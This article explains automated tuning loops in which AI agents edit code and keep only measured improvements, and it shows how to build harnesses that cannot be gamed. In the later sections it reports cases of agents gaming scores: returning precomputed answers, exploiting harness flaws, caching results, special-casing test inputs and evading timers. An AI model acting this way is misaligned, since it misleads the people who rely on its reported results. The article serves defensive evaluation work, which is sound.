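# Automated performance tuning that keeps only measured improvements

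## How a keep-only-if-better tuning loop works

A keep-only-if-better tuning loop improves software by trial and measurement. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, proposes a change to some code. A script runs the changed code, checks that it still works and measures its performance. The agent keeps the change if the result beats the best one so far and undoes it otherwise. Each attempt is logged either way, and the agent then tries its next idea. The loop often runs all night and sometimes for days.

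The pattern spread in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a small project in which an agent tuned the training of a language model. Within days, other people had applied the same loop to ordinary code.

### A 20-second build

Suppose a software project takes 20.0 seconds to build, that is, to turn its source files into something that runs, and a developer sets an agent to cut that time. Build time is then the *metric*, the number the loop tries to improve. The 20.0 seconds of the untouched version is the *baseline*. A script called the *harness* builds the project, checks the output and reports the time. Each change the agent proposes is a *candidate* until the loop accepts or rejects it, and the best version kept so far is the *incumbent*, which the next candidate has to beat. The first hour might look like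 this (the numbers are invented):

| Change | Build time | Tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 s | pass | baseline |
| Stop type-checking outside libraries | 17.6 s | pass | keep |
| Switch to a different bundling tool | crash | – | revert |
| Compile files in parallel | 18.3 s | pass | revert |
| Delete 200 source files | 9.1 s | fail | revert |
| Compress the output less | 17.5 s | pass | keep |

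Parallel compilation was much faster than the baseline but was rejected because it didn't beat the incumbent, the best version so far, which took 17.6 seconds. Deleting files gave the fastest time but was rejected because it failed the tests. The tests act as a *guard*, a pass-or-fail limit that a candidate must meet whatever its score.

The result in the last row is doubtful. Two timings of the same code will differ a little because the machine warms up or another program starts running. This variation is *noise*, and a difference of a tenth of a second on a 17-second build could easily be noise. The *acceptance rule* decides from the measurements whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The table uses *greedy acceptance*, which keeps any candidate that scores even slightly better. Sooner or later this rule will produce a *false acceptance*, in which it keeps a candidate that is no better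 than the incumbent.

An engineer at Shopify, the e-commerce company, ran almost exactly this loop on Polaris, the company's library of interface components, starting from a baseline build time of 19.1 seconds. Simply asking an agent to reduce the time had already failed because the agent attempted one big fix that broke the build. With the loop, the agent tested one hypothesis at a time, keeping the change if the build ran faster and dropping it if the build slowed or crashed. It found that a build for visual tests ran the whole packaging pipeline before a tool recompiled everything from source anyway, and that another step processed all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. The engineer reports a build 65% faster, but then mentions manually removing the loop's "ugly hacks", such as deleting many files, and gives no build time for the version that remained. The 65% may therefore include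 gains from changes that were unfit to ship.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch applies the loop to a training script. The script trains a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU), and the agent tries to make it produce a better model. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads and prepares the training text and contains the function that scores a finished model. Nobody edits it during a run.
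- `train.py` holds the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop, about 630 lines in all. The agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The human edits this one.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets the same task for an agent and lists what the ban on changing `prepare.py` protects, including the time budget, the amount of text in the evaluation, the code that feeds in the data and the scoring function. The agent also may not alter the data files or install new packages.

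The metric is validation loss in bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower values are better.

bits per byte = (sum of −ln *p* over all tokens in the validation text) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in that text)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and a token is the unit of text the model reads, often a word or part of one. Dividing by bytes matters because the agent may change almost anything, including the set of tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token goes up even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Loss per byte avoids this because the number of bytes in the text stays the same whichever tokens the model uses.

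Every candidate trains for exactly five minutes of clock time, excluding startup, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 overnight. The fixed time also lets one score reflect both speed and quality, because a change that makes each training step faster allows more steps. However, as Karpathy notes, scores from different hardware aren't comparable. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026), which used his project as a test bed, reports a score of about 0.991 for his default configuration on a newer GPU, compared with his own baseline of 0.9979. That difference, without any tuning, is about a quarter of the improvement he got from a full night of tuning.

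For the loop itself, git does most of the bookkeeping. Git is the version-control system that most programmers use; it stores each saved state of the code as a "commit" and can return to any of them. An adaptation of *autoresearch* for Apple computers carries the instruction file with some additions of its own, and one cycle in it goes like this:

1. The agent looks at the current commit on a branch (a separate line of versions) that it created for this run.
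2. It edits `train.py` to try one idea, and commits the edit.
3. It runs the script and sends the printed output to a file, because hours of output would otherwise fill up the limited text the model can keep in view.
4. It reads the score. If there is none, the run crashed; the agent reads the end of the output file, tries a few fixes and then gives up on the idea.
5. It adds a row to a results table, which stays outside git so that undoing a change does not erase the record of it.
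6. If the score improved, the branch moves forward and the candidate becomes the incumbent. If not, the agent resets the code to where it was.

The agent first runs the code unchanged to record a baseline. Any run that takes longer than ten minutes counts as a failure. The instructions forbid the agent to stop, or even to ask whether it should continue, because "the human might be asleep". If it runs out of ideas, it should reread the code, combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical.

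The acceptance rule is looser than "keep only if better". The agent applies it itself, under instructions to weigh any gain against the added complexity. A gain of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it adds 20 lines of hacky code, but it is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. A much simpler script is worth keeping even with no gain.

### What a night of it produced

In an overnight run in early March 2026, the agent cut the validation loss by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, in 126 experiments. It started by applying several improvements from an earlier run, such as a smaller batch (the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights). Most of the new improvements it found involved weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or how the script sets the weights before training.

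Most attempts fail. The investor Garry Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reproduces Karpathy's chart of another run, which lists 15 kept improvements from 83 experiments. That is 18%, or 17% without the baseline, which the chart counts as an improvement. Tan also reports that in a bigger version on eight GPUs, the agent had kept 29 of 276 changes, or about 11%. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports a two-day run of 700 experiments that yielded 20 improvements, or under 3%. Applied together to a larger model, those 20 improvements sped up its training by 11%. The runs differ in hardware and starting point, so the three shares don't establish a trend, but one would expect a falling yield from a loop that finds the easy gains first.

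### Older tuners, and what the agent adds

Programs have tuned other programs by measurement since at least the 1990s. ATLAS, a linear algebra library from that decade, generated many versions of its matrix multiplication routine during installation, timed each on the user's machine and kept the fastest. FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms, can time several ways of splitting up a calculation before choosing one. Later tools such as OpenTuner search through a compiler's hundreds of optimization switches. All of these tools can work from a set of variants and their measured times, without an explanation of why one variant is faster.

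Hyperparameter search is the machine learning version of this kind of tuning. Hyperparameters are the settings that a person chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the number of layers. Ferreira and colleagues describe the standard methods. Random search samples settings at random. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings, then uses the model to choose the most promising settings to try next. The evolution strategy CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it toward the ones that scored well.

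Language models then made it possible to search over programs. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the similar ShinkaEvolve, a model writes new variants of a program, building on earlier variants selected by score. Ferreira and colleagues note that either system could perform autoresearch's task. In 2025, the developer Geoffrey Huntley began feeding a coding agent the same prompt repeatedly until the job was done, a simpler method he called the Ralph Wiggum technique. According to Tan, Karpathy took that loop and replaced the software tests with validation loss.

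Some critics complain that autoresearch is nothing new. Kahn reports that some said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, which Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. In hopechong's (2026) Hacker News thread on *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, one commenter felt that the trend "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning", and another thought Bayesian optimization would have found most of the changes much sooner. Karpathy called the complaint "wrong and short-sighted", because the agent learns from one experiment to the next and can rewrite the code freely. He also conceded that without more specific instructions the agent falls back on something close to hyperparameter tuning, and that he had considered the name "autotune".

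*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents that only adjust numeric settings within a fixed design would offer little beyond the classical tools. The chart of the 83-experiment run gives considerable support to critics who see the loop as hyperparameter tuning. Its labels spell out eleven kept changes besides the baseline, and every one only changes the value of an existing setting, such as halving the batch size, adding one more layer, or raising the learning rate for the embeddings.

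A classical tuner can only adjust the settings someone has listed for it. Ferreira and colleagues built their list by extracting every named constant from the training script, 14 hyperparameters in all, and set the permitted ranges by hand. Four of the eleven changes in Karpathy's chart adjust numbers that are not on that list, including the base frequency of the model's position encoding and the length of its short attention window. A fifth uses a pattern of attention windows that is not among their permitted options. The agent could make all five changes because it could read the script and edit any line. Even so, given the same GPU time, the best classical tuners outperformed the agent that edited code.

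A later round on the larger setup gives better evidence for Karpathy's side. He told the agent to look for ideas in another open-source project, and besides doing a lot of tuning, it wrote new architectural parts, some of which helped. In hopechong's thread he described these as "new PyTorch code" (PyTorch is the programming library the script uses). That round cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 1.8 hours to 1.65. So the agent can go beyond tuning, though here it needed a human to tell it where to look.

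The agent changes where candidates come from. Selection works as it did in ATLAS: measure each variant, keep the best one.

### What the loop takes for granted

Because the loop judges every change by its measured score, it can only be trusted under three assumptions.

The metric has to reflect the goal, but it is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that can improve while the real goal does not. For example, if five minutes of training stands in for a full run, a change that speeds up learning in those five minutes might level off at a worse loss later. Benchmarks for ordinary code have the same problem. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran the loop on Liquid, the company's template engine, and cut combined parsing and rendering time on the benchmark by 53%. He called this "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Guards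 such as tests have to cover what the proxy leaves out. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the effort would have been impossible without Liquid's suite of 974 unit tests.

The measurement has to be accurate enough to distinguish a better candidate from a lucky one. Karpathy's chart lists a 5% warmup, a short phase of rising learning rate at the start of training, among the kept improvements, but the gain did not reproduce in the later overnight run. The first result may have been luck, or warmup may have helped only in combination with the settings used that day; one run of each version isn't enough to tell which. On the Apple adaptation of *autoresearch*, training speed alone varies by about 3 to 5% between identical runs. The loop also scores every candidate on the same validation text, the *selection set*, and uses those scores to decide what stays. After a hundred or more comparisons,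 some of the apparent gain may be a fit to that particular text. Measuring how much requires a *held-out set*, data that never decides what stays, and the loop does not use one.

The agent must also be unable to change the measurement. In autoresearch, only a sentence in the instructions keeps the agent away from the scoring code, and Karpathy suggests running it with all permissions disabled so that it never has to wait for approval. The file the agent may edit, `train.py`, also affects the measurement. It reads the time limit from the locked file but decides when to stop training, and it calls the locked scoring function but prints the final score itself. An agent that edited the timing or the printed score could report a lower loss without training a better model. Improving the score by exploiting the measurement is called *gaming*, or reward hacking, and it doesn't always require access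 to the harness. The agent at Shopify that removed files gave the build less to do without changing the timer, and the engineer had to find and reject such changes by hand.

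## Choosing the number to improve and the limits no change may cross

Someone has to choose a command that prints one number for the loop to improve, because the loop can't act on a goal like "make it faster". They also have to decide which changes to reject, however much those changes improve the number.

The engineer who sped up the Polaris build was first bothered by the library's automated checks, which took 30 minutes after every small change and often failed at random. According to Shopify, the engineer chose build time as the metric because every check has to build Polaris first. Build time is quick to measure and needs no judgement, but it is only part of the wait. Cutting the 19.1-second build by 65% saves about 12 seconds, which is under 1% of the 30 minutes if each run builds the library once. The engineer later ran the loop on three other metrics to shorten the checks further.

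The first version of the loop had only one limit, that the build must not crash, so the engineer had to weed out hacks such as the deleted files by hand. The engineer's published tool, *pi-autoresearch*, has since added an optional script of tests and type checks that runs after every successful benchmark and blocks the change if any check fails (davebcn87, 2026). The time those checks take doesn't count toward the metric, so adding a test doesn't look like a slowdown.

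*Autoresearch to Optimize Powerlifted* (2026) gives the brief for speeding up Powerlifted, an AI planning program, as "make search faster without changing what it does". Search speed is the metric. Defining the limit is usually more work, because somebody has to turn "what it does" into checks that a script can run.

### Fixed time or fixed work

Most code tuning fixes the work and measures the time. Autoresearch instead fixes the time at five minutes and measures how good the model gets. A third option is to fix the quality and measure the time taken to reach it. Nanochat, the larger project that Karpathy cut down to make autoresearch, has a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2, and the record was 2.02 hours when autoresearch came out, according to adlrocha in *Auto-research*.

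The drawback of a fixed time budget is that the best model depends on the machine. Suppose a larger model learns more from each training step than a smaller one but takes twice as long per step. A fast GPU might fit 500 of the larger model's steps into five minutes, enough for it to win. A machine ten times slower fits only 50, so the larger model barely begins to learn and the smaller one wins. Karpathy counts this partly as an advantage, since the loop finds the best model for the hardware at hand. Timings of fixed work also vary between machines, but every machine does the same work, whereas under a fixed budget a slower machine does less of it.

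Bits per byte also allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.8 (in natural-log units), and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 3.5. The second model's loss per token is 25% higher, but both score 1.01 bits per byte. In the original project, the locked `prepare.py` builds the tokenizer, so an agent that obeys the rules can't change it. Comparing across tokenizers matters more to people who adapt the project, since Karpathy suggests cutting the vocabulary from 8,192 tokens to as few as 256 on small computers. He also suggests using simpler text on those machines, and bits per byte doesn't correct for a change in text.

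### The average and the worst cases

When a program handles many requests, its mean latency can fall while some users wait longer, so engineers also track percentiles. The p99 latency, for example, is the time within which 99% of requests finish. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, can lower a language model server's average latency but raise its p99, because rejected drafts add work. Sometimes the choice of percentile changes which option looks better. *AMV-L* (2026) compares two policies for managing an AI agent's stored memories. Discarding the least recently used memories gave a lower median and 95th percentile latency, but the paper's own policy had a lower p99, at 1,233 milliseconds against 1,453.

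Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when only the objective changes in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*. They had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a GPU's batch, which has limited room. The baseline was first come, first served. They kept the model, harness and search budget the same and ran each objective five times. They tuned the rules on two days of real request streams and tested them on five later days.

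| What the search optimized | Average gain | Streams that got worse | Average cost change on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| Mean, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | +12.2% |
| 95th percentile | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
| 99th percentile | 8.7% | under 0.01% | −4.6% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |

The code tuned on the mean rejected low-value requests to save room for better ones. This works well on long streams. On short ones, the better requests never arrive and the saved room goes unused, but gains on other streams outweigh this loss in the average. Adding difficult streams didn't help, because their results were also averaged.

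All five objectives in the table work on the paired difference, the candidate's cost minus the baseline's cost on the same input:

Δ(input) = cost of candidate − cost of baseline

The last objective is the average of Δ over the 5% of inputs where the candidate compares worst, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. If this average is below zero, the candidate is also better on average across all inputs, because the average over the worst 5% can't be better than the overall average. A percentile shows only where the tail begins, while this average also reflects how bad the results in the tail are.

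The safer objective gave up more than half of the average gain, but the size of that loss is uncertain because the 29.8% varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 17.3 points). The study measured the value of the admitted requests rather than speed. Still, the pairing applies directly to code, where a tuner can run both versions on the same inputs and look at the largest slowdowns. This requires many inputs, because the worst 5% of 20 test files is only one file.

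### Inputs that stand for real use

The programmer Elliot Smith encountered the problem of choosing inputs while testing how well an agent could work under fixed limits. In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, Smith (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a file compressor. The metric was compressed size, with two guards. The decompressed file had to match the original exactly, and neither compressing nor decompressing a file could take more than 300 seconds. Smith started with a stub that copied its input and ran ten iterations at about $4 each, clearing the agent's context before each one. In the first iteration, the agent wrote a version of LZSS, a method that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and it extended that version in the other nine.

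The test files included video, audio, text and random data. Smith first converted some of them to less compressed formats so that they could be compressed further. Random data barely compresses, but it shows whether an algorithm makes such files bigger. The largest file was about 150 MB. Smith thought compression probably mattered more for larger files, but using them would have made the loop very slow.

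A loop that needs hundreds of runs often has to accept this kind of compromise. It can limit the harm by screening changes on inputs that run quickly and confirming them on the real workload. The *local research protocol* of one language-model tuning project has three such levels of testing and forbids comparing scores between them.

Smith also had to decide how to combine the results for all the files into one score. He divided total compressed bytes by total original bytes, after considering an average of each file's percentage saving. Suppose a candidate shrinks a 150 MB video by 2% and a 1 MB text file by half. It saves 2.3% of the total bytes, but the average saving per file is 26%. An agent scored on total bytes will work on the video, which suits someone who pays for storage but not someone with thousands of small text files.

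The time limit was mainly meant to catch endless loops. Smith deliberately left speed out of the metric, so a compressor that took 290 seconds to save one more byte would pass. Neither guard covered the size of the compressor, so an agent could have stored the test files inside the program and "compressed" each one to a few bytes. Smith's agent used conventional methods instead. The Hutter Prize, a long-running compression contest, closes this loophole by adding the size of the decompressor to the score.

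### When speed costs memory

Suppose the baseline does a job in 10.0 seconds with 500 MB of memory, and the first candidate does it in 9.0 seconds with 700 MB. That is 10% less time for 40% more memory. Whether the loop should keep the candidate depends on how it handles the second goal:

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit of 800 MB | 700 is under 800 | keep |
| Memory limit of 600 MB | 700 is over 600 | reject |
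| Weighted sum, 90% time and 10% memory | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.95 | keep |
| Weighted sum, 50% each | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.15 | reject |
| Non-dominated set | faster, but uses more memory | keep both versions |

The weighted sums divide each quantity by its baseline value, so the baseline scores 1.00 and lower is better.

A hard limit is the easiest rule for an unattended loop, because the metric stays a single number. Server operators often work this way. *Improving LLM Performance Through Black-Box Online Tuning* (2026), for example, maximizes throughput while keeping p99 latency within a target such as 1.2 seconds. The weakness is that resource use below the limit doesn't count against a change. With 800 MB allowed, a candidate that saves 0.1% of the time and uses 790 MB passes, leaving only 10 MB for a better idea that also needs memory. The limit should also be set relative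 to the baseline, not the last kept version. If each change may use 10% more memory than the last version, ten kept changes can multiply memory use by 2.6.

A weighted sum avoids the abrupt cutoff of a hard limit, but the team must decide how much time counts relative to memory. In the example, the candidate breaks even when time counts exactly four times as much as memory, and few teams could say whether their ratio is three or five. The sum can also miss good compromises. According to *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), fixed weights find only the solutions on the convex parts of a trade-off curve. Suppose a second candidate takes 7.0 seconds and 900 MB. The first candidate beats the baseline only if time counts more than four times as much as memory, and the second candidate only if time counts less than twice as much. No weights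 satisfy both conditions, yet anyone with 750 MB to spare would want the first candidate.

A tuning loop can keep the non-dominated set, which contains every version that no other version dominates. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. *MOAE* (2026) keeps candidates this way while tuning how AI agents carry out tasks. *GA4GC* (2025) uses the same rule to choose settings for a code-optimizing agent, weighing the resources the agent consumes against the speed of the code it writes. The loop then no longer has a single best version, so a person has to choose one at the end. The rule is also very permissive, since a version that is 0.1% faster than all the others is kept even if it uses twice the memory.

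For speeding up one program overnight, it is usually better to improve one metric and set hard limits on everything else. Recording the other quantities still helps, because a person can then see memory use rising toward its limit. In *autoresearch-create*, davebcn87 tells the agent to record them on every run.

The limits have to be achievable together. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent tuning a model, rather than speeding up code, for an Amazon system that sorts books into nested clusters. The metric was a weighted sum of book similarity at three levels of the hierarchy, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent could raise the score just by allowing more clusters, and it did so until many of the deepest ones held a single book. The team then limited the number of levels and added a measure of cluster usability. In more than 150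 experiments across 15 runs, no version met the targets for similarity, genre purity and cluster size all at once. The team concluded that the goals conflicted and that more tuning wouldn't fix this.

### Small gains bought with complicated code

Run time doesn't measure the complexity a change adds, and every later change has to build on that complexity. Karpathy's rule is to weigh each gain against the added complexity. Verdent, a maker of AI coding tools, calls this "a research philosophy, not an algorithm", which is fair because the agent does the weighing and could judge the same change differently from one run to the next.

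A stricter alternative is to require a minimum gain. In one of the Amazon systems, Chandran and colleagues kept a candidate only if it beat the best score by a set percentage. This rule is easy to enforce, but it rejects small, clean improvements, which the Polaris engineer argued are what make the loop worthwhile. Thirty changes that each cut run time by 1% reduce it by 26% in total, but a 2% threshold would reject them all. A limit on added lines per unit of gain would target complexity more directly, although an agent could meet it by writing denser code. It seems best to use a numerical threshold for noise and have a reviewer judge complexity, with Karpathy's rule as a first filter.

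### Four ways a metric stops tracking the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four ways this happens, all of which can occur in a tuning loop.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. In the simplest model the measured gain *M* is the true gain *G* plus random error, so the candidates with the highest *M* tend to have lucky errors as well as real gains. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected true gain is

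E[*G* | *M*] = *M* × var(*G*) ÷ (var(*G*) + var(error))

When true gains and measurement errors vary equally, a candidate that measures 4% faster is on average only 2% faster. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of inexact metric avoids this overestimate, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of metric failure to beat, because one can calculate the expected shortfall and subtract it. Both are right, because the subtraction corrects the estimate but the loop may still have picked the wrong candidate.

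In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into a region where the earlier relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. For example, a server that groups requests into larger batches uses its GPU more fully, and up to a point users barely notice the added delay. Past that point, requests queue up and p99 latency jumps. A loop that maximizes throughput will keep increasing the batch size anyway, and measurements from smaller batches give little warning of the jump.

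Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. This can happen when the number of memory allocations is used as a convenient, low-noise substitute for run time. Programs that create fewer objects in memory often run faster, but a change could replace thousands of small allocations with one huge block reserved in advance, which would greatly reduce the count without changing the run time.

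The adversarial kind involves a second party with its own aims. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a story in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent changes something that affects the metric but that the person setting the target had assumed was constant. This fits the Polaris case well, since the engineer assumed the build would keep processing the same files and the agent removed some. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing the random seed and narrowing the validation data among the known tricks in training loops.

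*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the original law wasn't about the regressional kind. The boundaries between categories are also unclear in practice. If an agent games the allocation count, the failure could be classed as causal or adversarial, depending on whether one treats the agent as a tool or as a party with its own aims.

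*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from over-optimizing a metric depends on how often the metric and the goal disagree by a very large amount. If such disagreements are common enough, pushing the metric further makes the goal worse. This suggests why even crude guards are valuable in a tuning loop. A change that deletes work the program is supposed to do produces a huge false gain, and a test suite that rejects it removes the kind of candidate that would otherwise win by the widest margin.

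People tend to discover late which guards they need, because the faults make the score look better. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) tuned prompts in a loop that required each edit to improve the metric and pass four checks. Experts added two of those checks only after reading samples of the output between sessions. They found, among other faults, that the model had drifted toward giving scores at the exact midpoint of each band, which had raised the metric.

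## Building an evaluation the agent cannot alter or fool

A metric and its limits are only as trustworthy as the harness that applies them. In autoresearch, only a written instruction keeps the agent away from the scoring code. Blocking access to that code closes the most obvious gap, but an agent can still get a false score without touching the harness, for example by storing an answer during one run and returning it in the next.

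Most of the evidence comes from kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation in AI models and scientific software, such as multiplying two matrices. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI agents speed up kernels from a collection of 722, and scores their code with an unusually well-protected harness. The agents worked much as they would in a tuning loop, submitting a version, receiving a score and refining the code in small edits.

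### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrote PyTorch operations as kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and then evolved the fastest ones further. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025). But *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of only 1.34 times across all 250 tasks, with gains of more than 50 times on a few operations.

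People outside the company re-timed some of the kernels and could not confirm the gains. One re-timing showed a slowdown. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. By 24 February Sakana had apologized and said it had strengthened the harness. It said in its statement that the flaw had mattered "in a number of cases", and in the revised report "a small percentage of cases", but gave no count in either.

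Sakana had already found one such leak before it published results with this one still present. Halfacree's original article, written before the apology, reports that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues presented a new harness, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They also reran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard collection of kernel problems that Sakana had used the first time. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks they judged flawed.

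Two of the excluded tasks show what "flawed" meant. On one, the system's kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one 51 times faster than PyTorch. A diagonal matrix is zero off its diagonal, so the multiplication only requires scaling each row of the other matrix, but the baseline did not take that shortcut. Sakana's announcement had listed a 57-fold gain for the same operation. The other task, with a 124-fold gain, applied softmax to a list with a single entry. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the result was always 1, and the kernel wrote in that constant. Both kernels gave correct output, but the harness did not check whether the baseline was sensible or whether the output depended on the input.

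### Keeping the answer and the clock out of reach

NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluations of agents are especially hard to protect from gaming because agents can often write and run code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that altered tests or scoring code. In one case, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast kernel whose output the harness would compare with a known correct answer. The submitted code looked up the answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The harness checked that the answer was correct but not how the code obtained it.

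The remedy is to run the candidate in a process that contains neither the reference answer nor the timer. In *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), the timing program and the accuracy check run in separate processes that the candidate kernel can't reach. Budanaz and colleagues also isolate the agent, which works without administrator rights in a container (a sealed-off environment with its own files and processes) and sees only its workspace, the kernel to improve and some read-only instructions.

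An ordinary tuning loop can get most of this protection with little extra work. The harness, tests and reference outputs can be stored under a separate user account, in files the agent's account can't write to. For each candidate, the harness copies only the files the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project, runs that copy and writes the score itself. Changing the tests in the agent's own workspace then has no effect. Autoresearch would need restructuring to meet this standard, because the file the agent edits also prints the score.

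The environment should also limit the hardware a candidate can use. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, two of the agents' programs were supposed to run on the CPU but loaded code onto the GPU, which shared the same memory. The harness flagged both; otherwise, it would have recorded GPU speed as an improvement to CPU code. Similarly, if a software build can download finished files from a remote cache, a candidate could save time by not building anything.

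### Starting every run clean

A harness usually runs the same code several times to get a reliable timing, assuming that each run repeats the work. Code that caches its results breaks this assumption. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that some agents wrote kernels that computed the result once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored copy during the timed runs.

Budanaz and colleagues measured the effect of such protections by weakening their own. One task was to add up an array of numbers. With fixed inputs, an agent's code scored 5,309 times faster than the baseline because it stored the sum and returned it whenever the input looked the same. On new inputs it was 20 times faster. The code was a real improvement, but testing on fixed inputs had inflated the speedup by a factor of about 265.

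Clearing stored data between runs helps prevent a program from reusing earlier answers. *SOL-ExecBench* empties the GPU's cache before every timed run and moves the data to a different place in memory each time, so that a program can't recognize an input by its address. Changing the input is more reliable because an answer saved from an earlier run is then wrong. The harness in *HPCAgent-Bench* cycles through several inputs, in the same order for the baseline and the candidate, and checks the output again after timing. Before timing, it runs each version once, since a first run often includes one-off costs such as loading code. This warm-up uses a different input from the run that follows, so saving its result doesn't help in the timed run.

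For a build or a web service, a clean start means a new process and a known state for every cache on disk. If developers nearly always rebuild with a warm cache, a cold build is not a realistic test, so the harness can restore the same saved cache before every run. This also prevents one candidate from leaving files behind for the next.

### Hiding the inputs and how they were made

Fresh inputs also expose code that is fast only because it skips cases the tests don't cover. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the standard test inputs lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so the code checked for an array of the test's size and returned that array unchanged. It passed the correctness check with a reported 374-fold speedup.

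Zhang and colleagues now check each kernel on three further versions of the inputs, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 catches the ReLU shortcut. They keep the array sizes fixed because tuning a kernel for a particular size is a legitimate optimization. Robust-kbench instead allows tests on several sizes, and Lange and colleagues found that some simple kernels lost their advantage on sizes they hadn't been tuned for. Testing one size is reasonable for a team whose program always handles that size, while a team with varied requests is better off testing the sizes its users send.

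*HPCAgent-Bench* generates its inputs from two secret seeds. A seed is a number from which a program generates random data, and the same seed always gives the same data. One seed supplies the inputs for the scores an agent sees while it works, and the other supplies the inputs for the final grade. In a tuning loop, the first group would be the selection set and the second the held-out set. Each seed determines the array sizes and their contents, which come from three statistical distributions. An agent that learned the inputs behind the scores it sees would gain no advantage in the final grade.

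Secret seeds weren't enough for one task, because the agents could read the program that generated the inputs. The task was to find the first number above a threshold in an array. The generator always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way through the array, although the task didn't require this. Twelve final answers searched that stretch first and looked elsewhere only if they found nothing. They were correct on the generator's inputs for every seed, but would return the wrong number if an earlier one also qualified.

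The code might have looked like a sensible optimization to a reviewer, and nobody had tampered with anything. Budanaz and colleagues replaced the generator with one that agents can't read and that always plants an earlier match. The harness then rejected 35 of the 84 graded answers to that task, 33 of them because of the earlier match. In later runs with the new generator, all seven answers were correct and still 2.6 to 56 times faster than the baseline, so the shortcut had not been necessary for a large gain.

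The harness needs tests before a loop depends on it. Budanaz and colleagues audited the tasks they had taken from other collections and found 18 on which an answer that ignored its input had passed. Fourteen of the KernelBench problems still have this defect under the stricter check by Zhang and colleagues. Anyone setting up a loop can check for this defect in a few minutes by submitting deliberately broken candidates, such as one that returns zeros or repeats its previous answer. If any passes, the correctness check needs fixing.

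### Timing the whole job

A timer can be accurate and still miss part of the work. When a program hands a calculation to a GPU, it doesn't have to wait for the result, so a timer that stops too early measures only the handover. *SOL-ExecBench* and *RealisticTritonBench* both describe kernels that evaded the timer by running work outside what it measured. The harness in *HPCAgent-Bench* stops its clock only after confirming that the GPU and all parallel threads have finished.

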